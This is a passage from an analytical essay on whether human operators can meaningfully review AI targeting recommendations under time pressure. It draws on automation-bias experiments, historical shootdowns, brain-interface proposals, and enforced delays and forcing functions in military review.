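Much of the disagreement may come from the order in which people see the AI's recommendation and make their own decision. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which reviews earlier experiments, hurried people may stay close to whatever came first. They are less likely to move away from a recommendation they see before deciding, and less likely to change their minds if they see it afterwards. Haste would then produce automation bias in the first case and algorithm aversion in the second. The drift-diffusion model gives a similar result when a recommendation shifts the starting point towards one answer and the person hurries.

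This would explain part of the pattern. The pathologists gave their own estimates first, but two weeks earlier, so by the second session the AI's figure was probably fresher in their minds. Operators of targeting software usually see the machine's label before forming a view. If order matters this much, experiments that ask for a person's own answer first may underestimate how often hurried reviewers accept what the software shows them.

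The difficulty of checking probably matters too. A reviewer without time to make the necessary enquiries must accept or reject the software's answer without knowing whether it is right. A rejection may then look like careful judgment, though the reviewer has examined no more than someone who approves.

Researchers also measure different things. Rice's team measured dependence and overall performance, Tatasciore and Loft measured the detection of errors, and Rosbach's team measured both the number of reversals and the size of the shift. Overall performance is a poor measure of checking. Suppose a machine recommends 900 justified strikes and 100 mistaken ones. A hurried reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time. A more careful reviewer who refuses half of the mistaken strikes, but also one in ten of the justified ones, is right only 86% of the time. The careful reviewer scores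 lower even though he prevents 50 mistaken strikes. He also blocks 90 justified ones, but the air force could reconsider many of those the next day.

More time doesn't always bring better judgment either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. The study observed how long people took without setting a limit, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. Perhaps people who already doubted the AI took longer. Participants with more at stake also tended to deliberate longer, yet they seemed somewhat more inclined to accept wrong advice.

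Most of these experiments also use advice that is wrong more often than an armed force would tolerate, which may make people look more careful than they would be at work. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has good reason to expect the next to be correct, and so is likely to check it less thoroughly.

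### Two shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the system that should have identified it as friendly had failed. Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

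Horowitz and Kahn describe these accidents as a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and add that established practice favoured the automatic settings. The crews therefore trusted the machine partly because they were following procedure, and a more sceptical operator might have had to go against his training. The British accident report on the Tornado says that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. They had a little time to think, but did not know that the aircraft was friendly.

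On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion, because the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft and the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The US Navy's investigation complicates this account. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a descending Iranian F-14. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

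The crew therefore seem to have settled early on an F-14 and then misread or overlooked the data that contradicted it, rather than weighing the machine's evidence and rejecting it. This fits the theory that hurried people stay with whatever comes first. The first label came from the software on the Patriot and from the crew on the Vincennes. A rule of always deferring to the machine might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado, and telling operators to trust their own judgment has the opposite weakness. In both cases somebody needed to compare the label with other evidence, which a deadline makes harder whether the crew tends to trust the machine too much or too little.

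### Training and enhanced operators

Practice can make people faster and more accurate at checking a machine's proposals, at least when the task is narrow. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested 40 French military aircrew in a virtual-reality cockpit. During a 15-minute low-altitude flight, they received ten proposals from simulated drones. Each proposal came with a picture and a statement about where a target lay relative to another object, and participants had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct.

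At first both groups made errors about half the time. Half of the statements were false, so they could have done as well by guessing. One group then practised on 160 similar statements for 45 minutes, with feedback after each. The next day its errors had fallen from 48% to 25%, and its average response time from 7.5 seconds to 6.0. The untrained group's errors fell only from 51% to 43%.

This is a large gain for 45 minutes of training, and it improved both speed and accuracy, which brain stimulation has not reliably done. But the trained crews still got one proposal in four wrong. The experiment also doesn't separate accepting false statements from rejecting true ones, so we can't tell whether training reduced ratification in particular. Some attacks require reading a map relationship correctly, but judging whether an attack is justified requires much more. All participants had the same ten-second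 limit, so it is also unclear whether training would still help with a five-second limit.

Judging from these experiments, when a machine's answer comes first and is hard to check, people with less time probably rely on it more and catch fewer of its mistakes. They don't stop thinking altogether, and the size of the effect varies widely. The time limits in the experiments on advice ran from 4 to 25 seconds. That range covers missile defence and the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer reportedly spent on each of Lavender's targets, though Kahn and colleagues think that report is probably wrong. It doesn't cover an officer who has three minutes for each of 200 targets and has been at work for nine hours. The experiments also don't show how often hurried officers miss a civilian whom the software failed to mark.

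The experiments on machine advice used unenhanced people, and the trials of brain stimulation described earlier measured how well people multitasked or stayed alert. We can't infer from either whether an operator who has taken a drug or received brain stimulation will catch more of a machine's errors. Stimulation that helped operators take in evidence faster might leave more time for checking, but if it only made them readier to commit, they might ratify the advice faster. A drug could also slow operators down, as modafinil did with chess players, which could help a reviewer who has time to spare but harm one who has ten seconds.

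Researchers could test this directly by giving half of the operators real stimulation and half a sham, varying the deadline separately, and including both wrong advice and objects that the software had failed to flag. They would need far more data than the small trial at Wright-Patterson collected. Detecting a fall from 18% to 12% in how often people follow wrong advice would take at least 550 rounds of wrong advice in each group, and more if each person supplied many of them. Researchers would also have to count how often people rejected right advice, since an operator who rejected all advice would get a perfect score for avoiding wrong advice.

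## Can a very fast human decision still be deliberate?

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, so the best evidence on fast deliberation comes from people who decide quickly without any enhancement. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied fire crew commanders, who must decide what to do while a building burns. The researchers expected each commander to compare two options at most, but the commanders usually thought of only one, and it was good enough.

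*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how an experienced fire commander makes such a decision. He recognises the fire as a kind he has met before, which brings a plan to mind. He imagines carrying it out and, if he foresees no problem, acts. Otherwise he adjusts the plan or, if that fails, considers the next one that occurs to him. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision.

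Suppose a commander thinks of sending his crew up the stairs, pictures them on the landing, notices that the ceiling beneath it is sagging, and keeps them outside. This might take eight seconds, but he had the relevant facts and time to weigh them, and his change of mind took effect, so he passes the working test. Recognition alone would not have been enough, because it gave him a plan but no reason to reject it, which he found only by deliberating, when he imagined the plan failing.

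A decision made in seconds can be deliberate, but the speed comes from long preparation. The fire commanders Klein studied had more than ten years of experience with real and imagined fires. By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

The method has a drawback for attacks, because a commander who stops at the first workable plan may never consider one that would harm fewer civilians, such as using a smaller bomb. The law of war requires attackers to choose, where feasible, weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

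### When does a quick judgment deserve trust?

Daniel Kahneman started with less faith in experts. As a young man in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, but he still felt sure of them. He and Klein expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

In "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein conclude that quick intuition deserves trust when the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had a chance to learn them through practice and good feedback. Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions, and some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. Experts who forecast political events years ahead do not meet these conditions, and their forecasts were no better than those of ordinary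 newspaper readers.

People can't tell whether an intuition is reliable by how it feels. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, regardless of its quality. If three screens show "hostile", a pilot may feel more confident because they agree, even if all three rely on a single judgment by the same software.

Targeting involves several kinds of judgment, and they meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

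| Judgment | Are the cues regular? | Does the person soon learn whether he was right? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this vehicle a tank? | Mostly, unless the enemy uses decoys | Yes, in training |
| Is this radar contact a missile? | Mostly | In a simulator, but real attacks are rare |
| Is this man a fighter? | Often not | Seldom |
| Who is in this building now? | Not very, since people come and go | Seldom, and late |
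| Would the civilian deaths be excessive? | No, and there is no agreed measure | No |

A 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein cite found real expertise among people who interpret photographs and poor performance among intelligence analysts. A person can also be expert in only part of a job. Weather forecasters, for example, are better at predicting rain than hail. Similarly, an officer who is very good at recognising launchers may feel just as sure when identifying the people standing next to one, with much less reason.

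Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them. An army that counted every man it killed as a fighter would give its analysts similarly misleading feedback, since each strike would seem to confirm their judgment.

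Kahneman and Klein agree that noticing when a situation is unfamiliar, and slowing down, is a mark of expertise. This is a defence of fast experts only if they have time to slow down, and unfamiliar situations are the ones their practice has prepared them for least. The *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after a quick decision in such a situation. The disaster led the US Navy to pay for research into decisions under stress, and in 1989 about 30 researchers met and founded the field that Klein's work now represents, whose members are the strongest admirers of quick experts.

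### Deliberating beforehand

A commander who has no time to deliberate during an attack can try to deliberate beforehand. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that the most important decision about a system nobody fully understands is whether to use it at all. By default, they think a commander should not use one unless she would otherwise run out of judgment, which they treat as a limited supply that tiredness and overload use up and rest restores.

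In their example, an enemy is massing forces but has not attacked. The commander can handle the present threats herself, but not if she also faces a second front or sabotage behind her lines. She might let software sort the surveillance, let it launch interceptors when certain triggers occur, or let it run the whole targeting process, but only against incoming missiles and drones. She can weigh these options for hours, so by the working test she can deliberate about them properly.

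However, she has deliberated about a rule, and the rule covers only what she could foresee. This is a bigger problem for buildings than for missiles over open sea. Wood and Rebera give the example of a soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sun. He is a lawful target, yet many people would hesitate to shoot him, and Wood and Rebera doubt that anyone could train a system on everything that might give a person pause. They want people with well-trained perception to handle such cases, but those people must then be present and have time to look.

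Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop but accept some human-supervised weapons under strict conditions. Supervision keeps someone available for cases the rule didn't cover, though it helps only if they have time to step in.

Wood and Rebera also rely heavily on the commander to be honest about her own limits. Nobody can measure how much judgment she has left, and if Kahneman and Klein are right about confidence, she may feel fine long after it has run low. Sensors might help. Britain's planned Tempest fighter will reportedly monitor the pilot's brain signals and let AI take over if he is overwhelmed or unconscious. This would spare an overloaded pilot from making decisions he can't think through, but it would give them to the machine just when he is least able to object.

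### The case for linking the brain to the machine

Some people think a direct brain link could keep the operator deliberating during the attack itself. Binnendijk and colleagues suggest that if AI pushes the pace of war beyond human decision-making, brain interfaces may be "the only way to have humans remain effectively engaged" in wartime decisions. They leave open whether an interface would let people make meaningful decisions at that pace, which is the point in dispute.

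Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle (2021), in *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command*, are more confident. They hold that such networks can keep the operator in the loop, "applying legal and ethical judgment", so that somebody remains responsible. They think the device would also need a shared form of command across the network and a "cyborg ethics" to govern it.

The argument has three premises:

1. Machines will set the pace of combat.
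2. A person who can't keep up with a machine doesn't control it.
3. A brain interface would let people keep up.

The first claim is true of some engagements but not others, as the time budgets showed. The second is correct but limited. The third is weak because an interface mostly speeds up perceiving and acting rather than judging. An operator who must send orders before he has had time to judge can keep up only by approving decisions already made.

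An interface can still help a pilot who has already realised that his drone is about to fire at an airliner, because saving a few tenths of a second may let his refusal arrive in time. Enemark, who opposes these devices, grants this benefit. The interface helps with the third condition of the working test, that a different answer would take effect, but does little for the other two.

Militaries can also keep somebody responsible without a brain link. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that when AI leaves nobody accountable, the cause is an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, since nothing in the technology requires it. An air force can, for example, name the officer who answers for a system. This doesn't give the officer time to think, but most brain interfaces wouldn't either.

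### Would a pilot still override the machine?

Enemark's main objection concerns two-way links, in which the drone's software also sends information straight into the pilot's brain. At present the pilot reads the software's conclusion on a screen and can doubt it. Enemark argues that if the conclusion arrived without passing through his eyes or ears, he might come to feel "at one" with the software. Overriding the software would then make no sense to him, because he would no longer experience its conclusion as separate from his own. He would still be in the loop, but his judgment would have no independent effect.

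The idea that a direct signal to the brain makes a person feel united with a machine is speculative, and the evidence from patients is mixed. Binnendijk and colleagues describe people with brain implants who felt artificial signals as sensations in their own hands, so a person can experience a machine's signal as part of himself. But a sensation of touch is much simpler than the belief that an aircraft is hostile. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, reports the opposite reaction in some patients with deep-brain stimulation implants, who felt "like a machine" or an "electric doll". Because of this discomfort, they could at least tell that something outside them was affecting them.

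Kamienski's own worry applies even without a feeling of unity. He compares devices that read and adjust the brain to a phone's autocorrect, which sometimes changes what a person meant before he notices. A pilot could feel normal while the device calmed a doubt he ought to have had.

Designers could respond by marking the machine's messages. Pilots already hear warning tones without mistaking them for their own thoughts, and an implant could accompany every recommendation with a distinctive sensation. I think this answers much of Enemark's objection about overriding, if the marking works under stress. But the marking only lets the pilot identify where a recommendation came from. He still has no evidence with which to judge it, just as he had none when recommendations appeared on a screen.

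Enemark cites the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale, who argued that some performance-enhancing drugs might leave soldiers in a dissociated state, not fully aware of what they are doing. A soldier in that state could fail to deliberate even with the facts, the time and the power to refuse.

Enemark's other objection concerns the safety of captured pilots rather than deliberation, and it applies only to implants. An enemy who captured a pilot and couldn't jam his implant might kill him for fear that he could still call in his drones. Captured pilots without implants would be in danger too, since the enemy couldn't easily tell who had one. An air force could design the link to shut down on capture, but this would protect pilots only if the enemy believed the link was off.

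### When advice becomes an order

A pilot can end up following the machine even without an implant. Writers on military AI often compare a soldier working with machines to a centaur, with a human head directing an animal body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect many teams to resemble the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a man's body. Software is better at planning and ranking targets than robots are at loading guns or crossing mud, so armies will find it easier to automate the thinking than the physical work. Warehouse staff already collect goods in the order software gives them.

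Formally, the software will only advise. But Sparrow and Henschke expect its advice to acquire the force of orders once the software is usually right and can draw on more sensors than any soldier, because ignoring it will then put lives at risk. They suspect this has already happened with the Phalanx gun and a similar American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, even though doctrine requires an operator to authorise each of the second system's engagements.

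Their premise that software outperforms soldiers at such tasks has become more plausible since 2023. That doesn't mean soldiers should always defer to it. Suppose software identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time and an officer 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 vehicles they will disagree about 23 times, and the software will be right in 19 of those cases. An officer who must choose between the two answers should choose the software's. But then all five of the software's mistakes will go through, including four that he would have caught. If somebody looks again whenever the two disagree, the army can stop those four mistakes, but it will also delay 19 correct identifications. That delay is acceptable when the vehicle will still be there in an hour, but not when a missile is on its way.

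Paul Scharre, who popularised the centaur, debated Sparrow on the U.S. Army War College podcast *AI* (2023). Scharre conceded that at chess, where teams of people and computers once beat either alone, the person now only gets in the way. But he argued that people should keep some tasks because machines ought not to do them, however well they perform, and that armed forces can choose which tasks to keep. This is a fair answer about what should happen, but Sparrow feared that competition would leave them no choice, and that it would take "a brave human being" to overrule the machine.

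That bravery matters for the third condition of the working test. If an officer faces an inquiry whenever he overrules the software and turns out to be wrong, but nobody blames him for following it, he is formally free to refuse but can hardly do so in practice. A faster brain would not change this. Sparrow and Henschke add that the contrast is overdrawn, since a squad that takes directions from software may still answer to a human officer. But the squad does not gain the ability to deliberate just because its officer has it.

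Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, offers a finer scale. In work published in 2016 he distinguished five levels of supervisory control:

1. A person deliberates about a particular target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets, and a person chooses from it.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto it.
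5. Software selects a target and attacks without a person.

Sharkey preferred the first level and would accept the second only if the person deliberated about each target. He rejected the third and fourth because of automation bias. He thought a veto with a deadline was especially bad, because doubts take time to form and the attack goes ahead unless the person objects in time.

On this scale, making the operator faster changes little. A pilot with a few seconds to stop his drone is at level four, and a brain interface would speed up his response but leave him at that level. To reach level one, he needs software that waits for him. But the levels are a rough guide, because they leave out what the person knows. An officer who must approve a machine's choice, but has an hour and the original video, may deliberate better than one who picks his own target from a five-year-old report.

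### Does the law need words?

A more extreme way to save time would be to skip the conscious decision. The brain can classify a target in about 200 milliseconds, before the person is conscious of having seen it, and a weapon could use that signal directly. Gregor Noll, a professor of international law, argues in *Weaponising Neurotechnology* (2014) that nobody operating such a weapon could apply the law of war.

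Noll bases his argument on proportionality, which requires a person to imagine harm that hasn't happened yet and weigh it against the military advantage. He thinks people do this by reasoning in language, which is why armed forces have legal advisers talk to commanders. A reflex in the visual system can't make this judgment. An army could add a human review before the weapon fires, but he says a serious review would use up all the time the weapon had saved.

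Noll goes too far if he means that every lawful judgment must be put into words at the time. The nurses who detected infections could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases, worked out which signs they had been using, and built a training course around them. A soldier who recognises an ambulance and holds his fire may likewise have a good reason before he can state it. This kind of recognition can be enough to tell a tank from an ambulance, but not to judge proportionality, because nobody ever gets the feedback that would train the intuition. Noll's argument therefore holds for proportionality.

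Whether review cancels the time saved also depends on how the brain signals are used. In the experiment where they re-sorted 2,500 images in about four minutes, an analyst who then studied the top 250 for ten seconds each would finish in 46 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for the full set. He would still examine every image he acted on, though he would miss some targets ranked lower. When the signal fires a weapon, there is no review unless someone adds it, and Noll is right that adding it would remove most of the speed advantage.

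His objection does not apply to some interfaces. In *Merging man and machine*, Koecke distinguishes two ways of firing a weapon through a brain interface. In the active mode, the soldier deliberately imagines pressing a button, so he can deliberate first. In the reactive mode, the device picks up the brain's response to a target before the soldier is aware of it. This mode fails the working test because it leaves him no time to weigh anything.

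Noll raises a further problem with systems that pool several people's brain signals, which researchers have found more accurate than using one person's. Each viewer contributes only a moment of recognition and none sees the whole situation, so an army could have an excellent detector without anyone having weighed the attack.

### One pilot, three kinds of help

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the kind of help an operator gets. A pilot's drone has tagged an aircraft as hostile, and he has 12 seconds to approve or refuse an attack. The aircraft is an airliner. His display shows its height, speed and identification code, which would reveal the mistake if he took them in and thought about them. Unaided, he needs 8 seconds to take in the evidence, 6 seconds to consider whether it fits an airliner and what would happen if he waited, and 1 second to give his order. That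 adds up to 15 seconds, 3 more than he has.

| Version | Taking in what he receives | Left for judging | Giving the order | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 8 s | 3 s | 1 s | No, too little time |
| Faster interface for orders | 8 s | 3.8 s | 0.2 s | No, too little time |
| Sharper perception | 4 s | 7 s | 1 s | Yes |
| Recommendation fed in directly | 0.2 s | 10.8 s | 1 s | No, he lacks the facts |

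The faster interface gives the operator 0.8 seconds more to judge. He was three seconds short, so the extra time is not enough, though it would have covered a shortfall of half a second.

With sharper perception, the operator takes in the same evidence in half the time, which leaves him 7 seconds to judge it. He knows the relevant facts and can refuse in time to stop the attack. He might still approve without thinking, which the test can't rule out, but he no longer has to. Training is currently the most likely way to gain this time, because it helped the French aircrew so much and brain stimulation has been unreliable. Better sensors or a clearer display could also provide it.

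The pilot who receives the recommendation directly has the most time to think but the least information to consider. "Hostile" reaches his brain almost at once, but the height, speed and code do not. He has nearly 11 seconds to consider whether to believe the recommendation, though if Enemark is right, he may not even question it. Designers could improve this version by sending him the evidence without the conclusion, or by holding the conclusion back until he had formed his own view. This would sharpen his perception, and the direct link might then pass.

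A heavier workload could easily make him fail the test, though. If the air force gave him two aircraft to judge in the same 12 seconds, he would have only one second per aircraft to decide whether to kill everyone on board.

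## How could machines or procedures be slowed, and does a pause restore judgment?

The other approach is to change the process so that the pilot has fewer aircraft to judge, or so that nothing happens until he has judged them. Armed forces already slow many attacks this way, and the law of war requires some of these delays.

### Pauses that armed forces already use

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States and Israel have never ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards both duties as customary law, which binds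 every state.

Several states have explained that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so the amount of checking the law requires depends partly on the time available. An officer with four seconds can verify almost nothing, while one planning to bomb a bridge next week can order new photographs. Fast software may raise the standard, since an army can hardly call a check infeasible if software can do it in a minute. The duty to suspend an attack when a problem becomes apparent also depends on someone watching the target after the attack is approved.

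American staff carry out these duties through routine checks that act as pause points. They compare the target with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected sites. They also estimate the harm to civilians, using a five-level method set out in a 2012 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction. At the first level, they mainly check whether the target is valid and whether anything civilian is nearby, and they can stop there if the risk looks low. Otherwise they make finer estimates that account for the weapon and the type of building, and at the fifth level they estimate how many civilians would be hurt or killed. If that figure exceeds a set limit, a more senior commander must decide. A military lawyer also advises on whether the attack would be legal. The process takes longest for attacks that endanger the most civilians, when extra time is most useful.

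These checks work only if they bring in facts that the people proposing the attack didn't have. On 7 May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that staff had checked the target against their databases, but the databases still placed the embassy at its old address. The staff had the time and authority to stop the attack, but another hour with the same databases would not have shown them the embassy's new location.

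### Slowing the review

Targeting software makes these checks harder because it produces recommendations faster than people can examine them. The simplest remedy is to cap how many recommendations the software may send per hour. If five reviewers should each have ten minutes per target, the cap is 30 an hour. A steadier flow may help even without a deadline. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which people matched their pace to the computer's, so very short waits rushed them into mistakes.

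But a cap on how many targets the software may show makes its ranking more important. If it finds 300 possible targets and may show only 30, the ranking determines which 270 nobody sees. This is Talbert's triage trap. Reviewers would need to check a sample of the rejected targets from time to time.

An enforced delay is even simpler. The "approve" button stays inactive for, say, 30 seconds after the evidence appears. This guarantees the reviewer time to consider the evidence, though he may not do so.

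Designers can also make the reviewer record his own judgment before he sees the machine's. If he enters "bus, probably civilian" after looking at the images and then learns that the software has labelled the object a missile launcher, he has a reason to look again. *First Impressions* (2026) offers some evidence that the order matters. An AI summary swayed people's product ratings more when they read it before other customers' reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. Shopping is very different from targeting, though, and the participants who saw the summary second had only read reviews, not recorded a judgment. The method also has a risk, since a reviewer may cling to a wrong first answer, as the crew of the *Vincennes* seem to have done.

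A second approver helps most when working separately from the first. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the machine's wrong labels and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% will get past both. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, trusts it, and catches only a quarter of what the first missed, 15% will get through. Even separate reviewers will often make the same mistake if they look at the same blurred picture. A stronger version assigns someone to argue against the attack. *Governing Acceleration*, a student essay by Anisha Mohammed in the Oxford Political Review, proposes independent teams to challenge the software's recommendations, along with structured delays for especially risky decisions.

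### Experiments on forced thought and delay

Psychologists and designers have tested several of these methods, though on decisions with much lower stakes. Doctors already used "cognitive forcing functions", such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which interrupt a quick judgment and make the person think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three times in four.

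Some participants saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to answer before seeing the advice, click to request it, or wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. The table gives the results for picking out the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
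| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people who had no AI did nearly twice as well on the same questions as people using those designs, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

The forcing design also brought no significant gain across all the questions. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once and about 67% with a forcing design. So the design probably helped people catch more errors but also led them to reject some good advice. That trade-off might be very good for an army that can reconsider a rejected target tomorrow, but poor for a ship under attack.

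The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other. The 30-second wait may have worked because the picture stayed on the screen, so people could form their own view before the advice arrived. A delay that starts after the advice has appeared may be less effective.

In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, Park (2020) reports experiments that he and his colleagues first published in 2019. People made simple visual judgments with advice from an algorithm that answered quickly or slowly. When the algorithm was slow, they followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own method with the algorithm's.

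People can also misread a delay. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes how people can read a slow answer as a sign of either care or incompetence. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human* (2020), Efendić and colleagues found that slow responses lowered people's trust in algorithms, apparently because people think prediction should be easy for a computer. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* warns that people who associate slowness with quality may instead trust a slow system too much. An officer who believes the software is using the delay to double-check its answer might check less himself, so he should know that the delay is meant to give him time to think.

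Rastogi and colleagues varied decision time in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020). In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with help from an AI that the researchers described as 85% accurate. After 15 practice cases, participants saw 36 test cases. In eight of these, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, creating an error that people who had learned the task could notice. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they rejected about one prediction in ten, however long they had. The extra time therefore seems to have helped them object when they had reason to, without making them more likely to object in general.

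This result is encouraging for enforced delays, but the sample was small and the estimate uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues contrast it with a study of shoppers' price judgments, in which time pressure did not significantly affect how close the judgments stayed to a suggested figure.

More recent work gives less support to forcing people to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. One group was first prompted to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, another to consider what would happen if a step changed, and a third to do both. A fourth group had no prompt. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than the "what if" group, but none of the prompted groups did significantly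 better than the group without a prompt. In a model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group judged the drafts less accurately than the unprompted group. Participants rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, although the group given both caught no more errors than the groups given one. An army could likewise adopt a checklist that its officers find helpful but that doesn't help them catch errors.

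Other designs have done better. Ghosh and colleagues cite experiments, including one from 2025, in which people relied on the AI less when they saw only part of its explanation and had to work out the rest.

These experiments make it likely that slowing people down can reduce ratification, but how much depends heavily on the task and the prompt. No participant had to decide whether to kill anyone, and most had little training in the task.

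### Does the pause bring anything new?

The second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues suggests one reason some pauses work better than others. They gave 479 people 40 cases, and the AI had low confidence in its prediction for half of them. One group had 18 seconds for every case. A second had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, but nobody told them why the time varied. A third had the same times and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. A fourth had 10 or 25 seconds at random, and a fifth worked without the AI.

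When the AI was both unsure and wrong, people given 18 seconds were right 36.4% of the time. People given 25 seconds without an explanation were right 37.5% of the time, and those given 25 seconds and told that the AI was unsure were right 43.8% of the time. No group was told this without also getting the longer time, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Over all cases, the groups' accuracy was nearly the same. On the cases where the AI was unsure and wrong, people without the AI were right 61.8% of the time, so even the most effective pause left people less accurate than they would have been without the advice.

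The difference between a bare delay and a pause that brings new information matters even more in targeting. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong. A reviewer can find four of the errors from the picture on the screen. The other six concern buildings whose roofs hide the people inside, so he would miss them even if he studied the same picture for an hour. If he uses five minutes to get a second drone's view or call a unit nearby, he might find eight of the ten.

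A delay alone can still help someone who has the evidence but hasn't taken it in, though it can't supply missing facts or knowledge. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, studied 1,706 people solving problems that invite well-known errors of judgment. They point out that someone who doesn't know the rule a problem requires may use extra time only to apply the wrong reasoning more carefully. A reviewer who has never learned what a grain store looks like from above may likewise become more certain that the building is a missile depot.

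Waiting alone sometimes brings new information, because the sensors keep running. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 would probably have seen the aircraft's label change if they had waited. A reviewer with a still photograph learns nothing new by waiting, and the photograph gets older. If a lawyer approves a strike at nine o'clock because the street is empty, and the aircraft arrives at eleven, someone has to check the street again.

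A well-designed pause point specifies what information must arrive before the attack goes ahead, such as a recent image or a report from a different kind of sensor. It also specifies who may cancel the attack if that information is unfavorable or never arrives.

### Can the attack wait?

A pause is affordable only if everything fits into the time budget:

machine time + checking time + time to carry out the order ≤ time budget

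The lorry in the table of time budgets will reach cover in 10 minutes. The figures below are invented. Staff need 6 minutes to find and identify the lorry without software, or 1 minute with software. They also want a second sensor's view and a lawyer's advice, which take 5 minutes. The order and the missile's flight take 2 minutes.

| | Staff alone | Software, result easy to verify | Software, result hard to verify |
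|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and identifying | 6 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| Verifying the software's result | – | 1 min | 5 min |
| Second sensor and lawyer | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Order and flight | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min |
| Total | 13 min | 9 min | 13 min |
| Fits into 10 minutes? | No | Yes | No |

In the middle column, the software saves enough time for the pause, as its supporters hope. In the last column, staff use all the time saved to check whether the software was right. They could then drop a check, let the lorry go, or follow it until it stops somewhere, which may give them hours. The officer on the ship has fewer choices. If he has 51 seconds to judge the slower missile, an enforced delay of 30 seconds leaves him 21 to act, but no pause is possible if he has only 4 seconds.

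*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes the same point about nuclear warning. Leaders have half an hour or less between a launch and impact, and governments hope AI will leave them more of that time by detecting the launch sooner. But even a very accurate system will occasionally raise a false alarm, and acting on one would be catastrophic, so somebody has to check every alarm. Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking may use up the time gained, especially if nobody can see how the system reached its conclusion.

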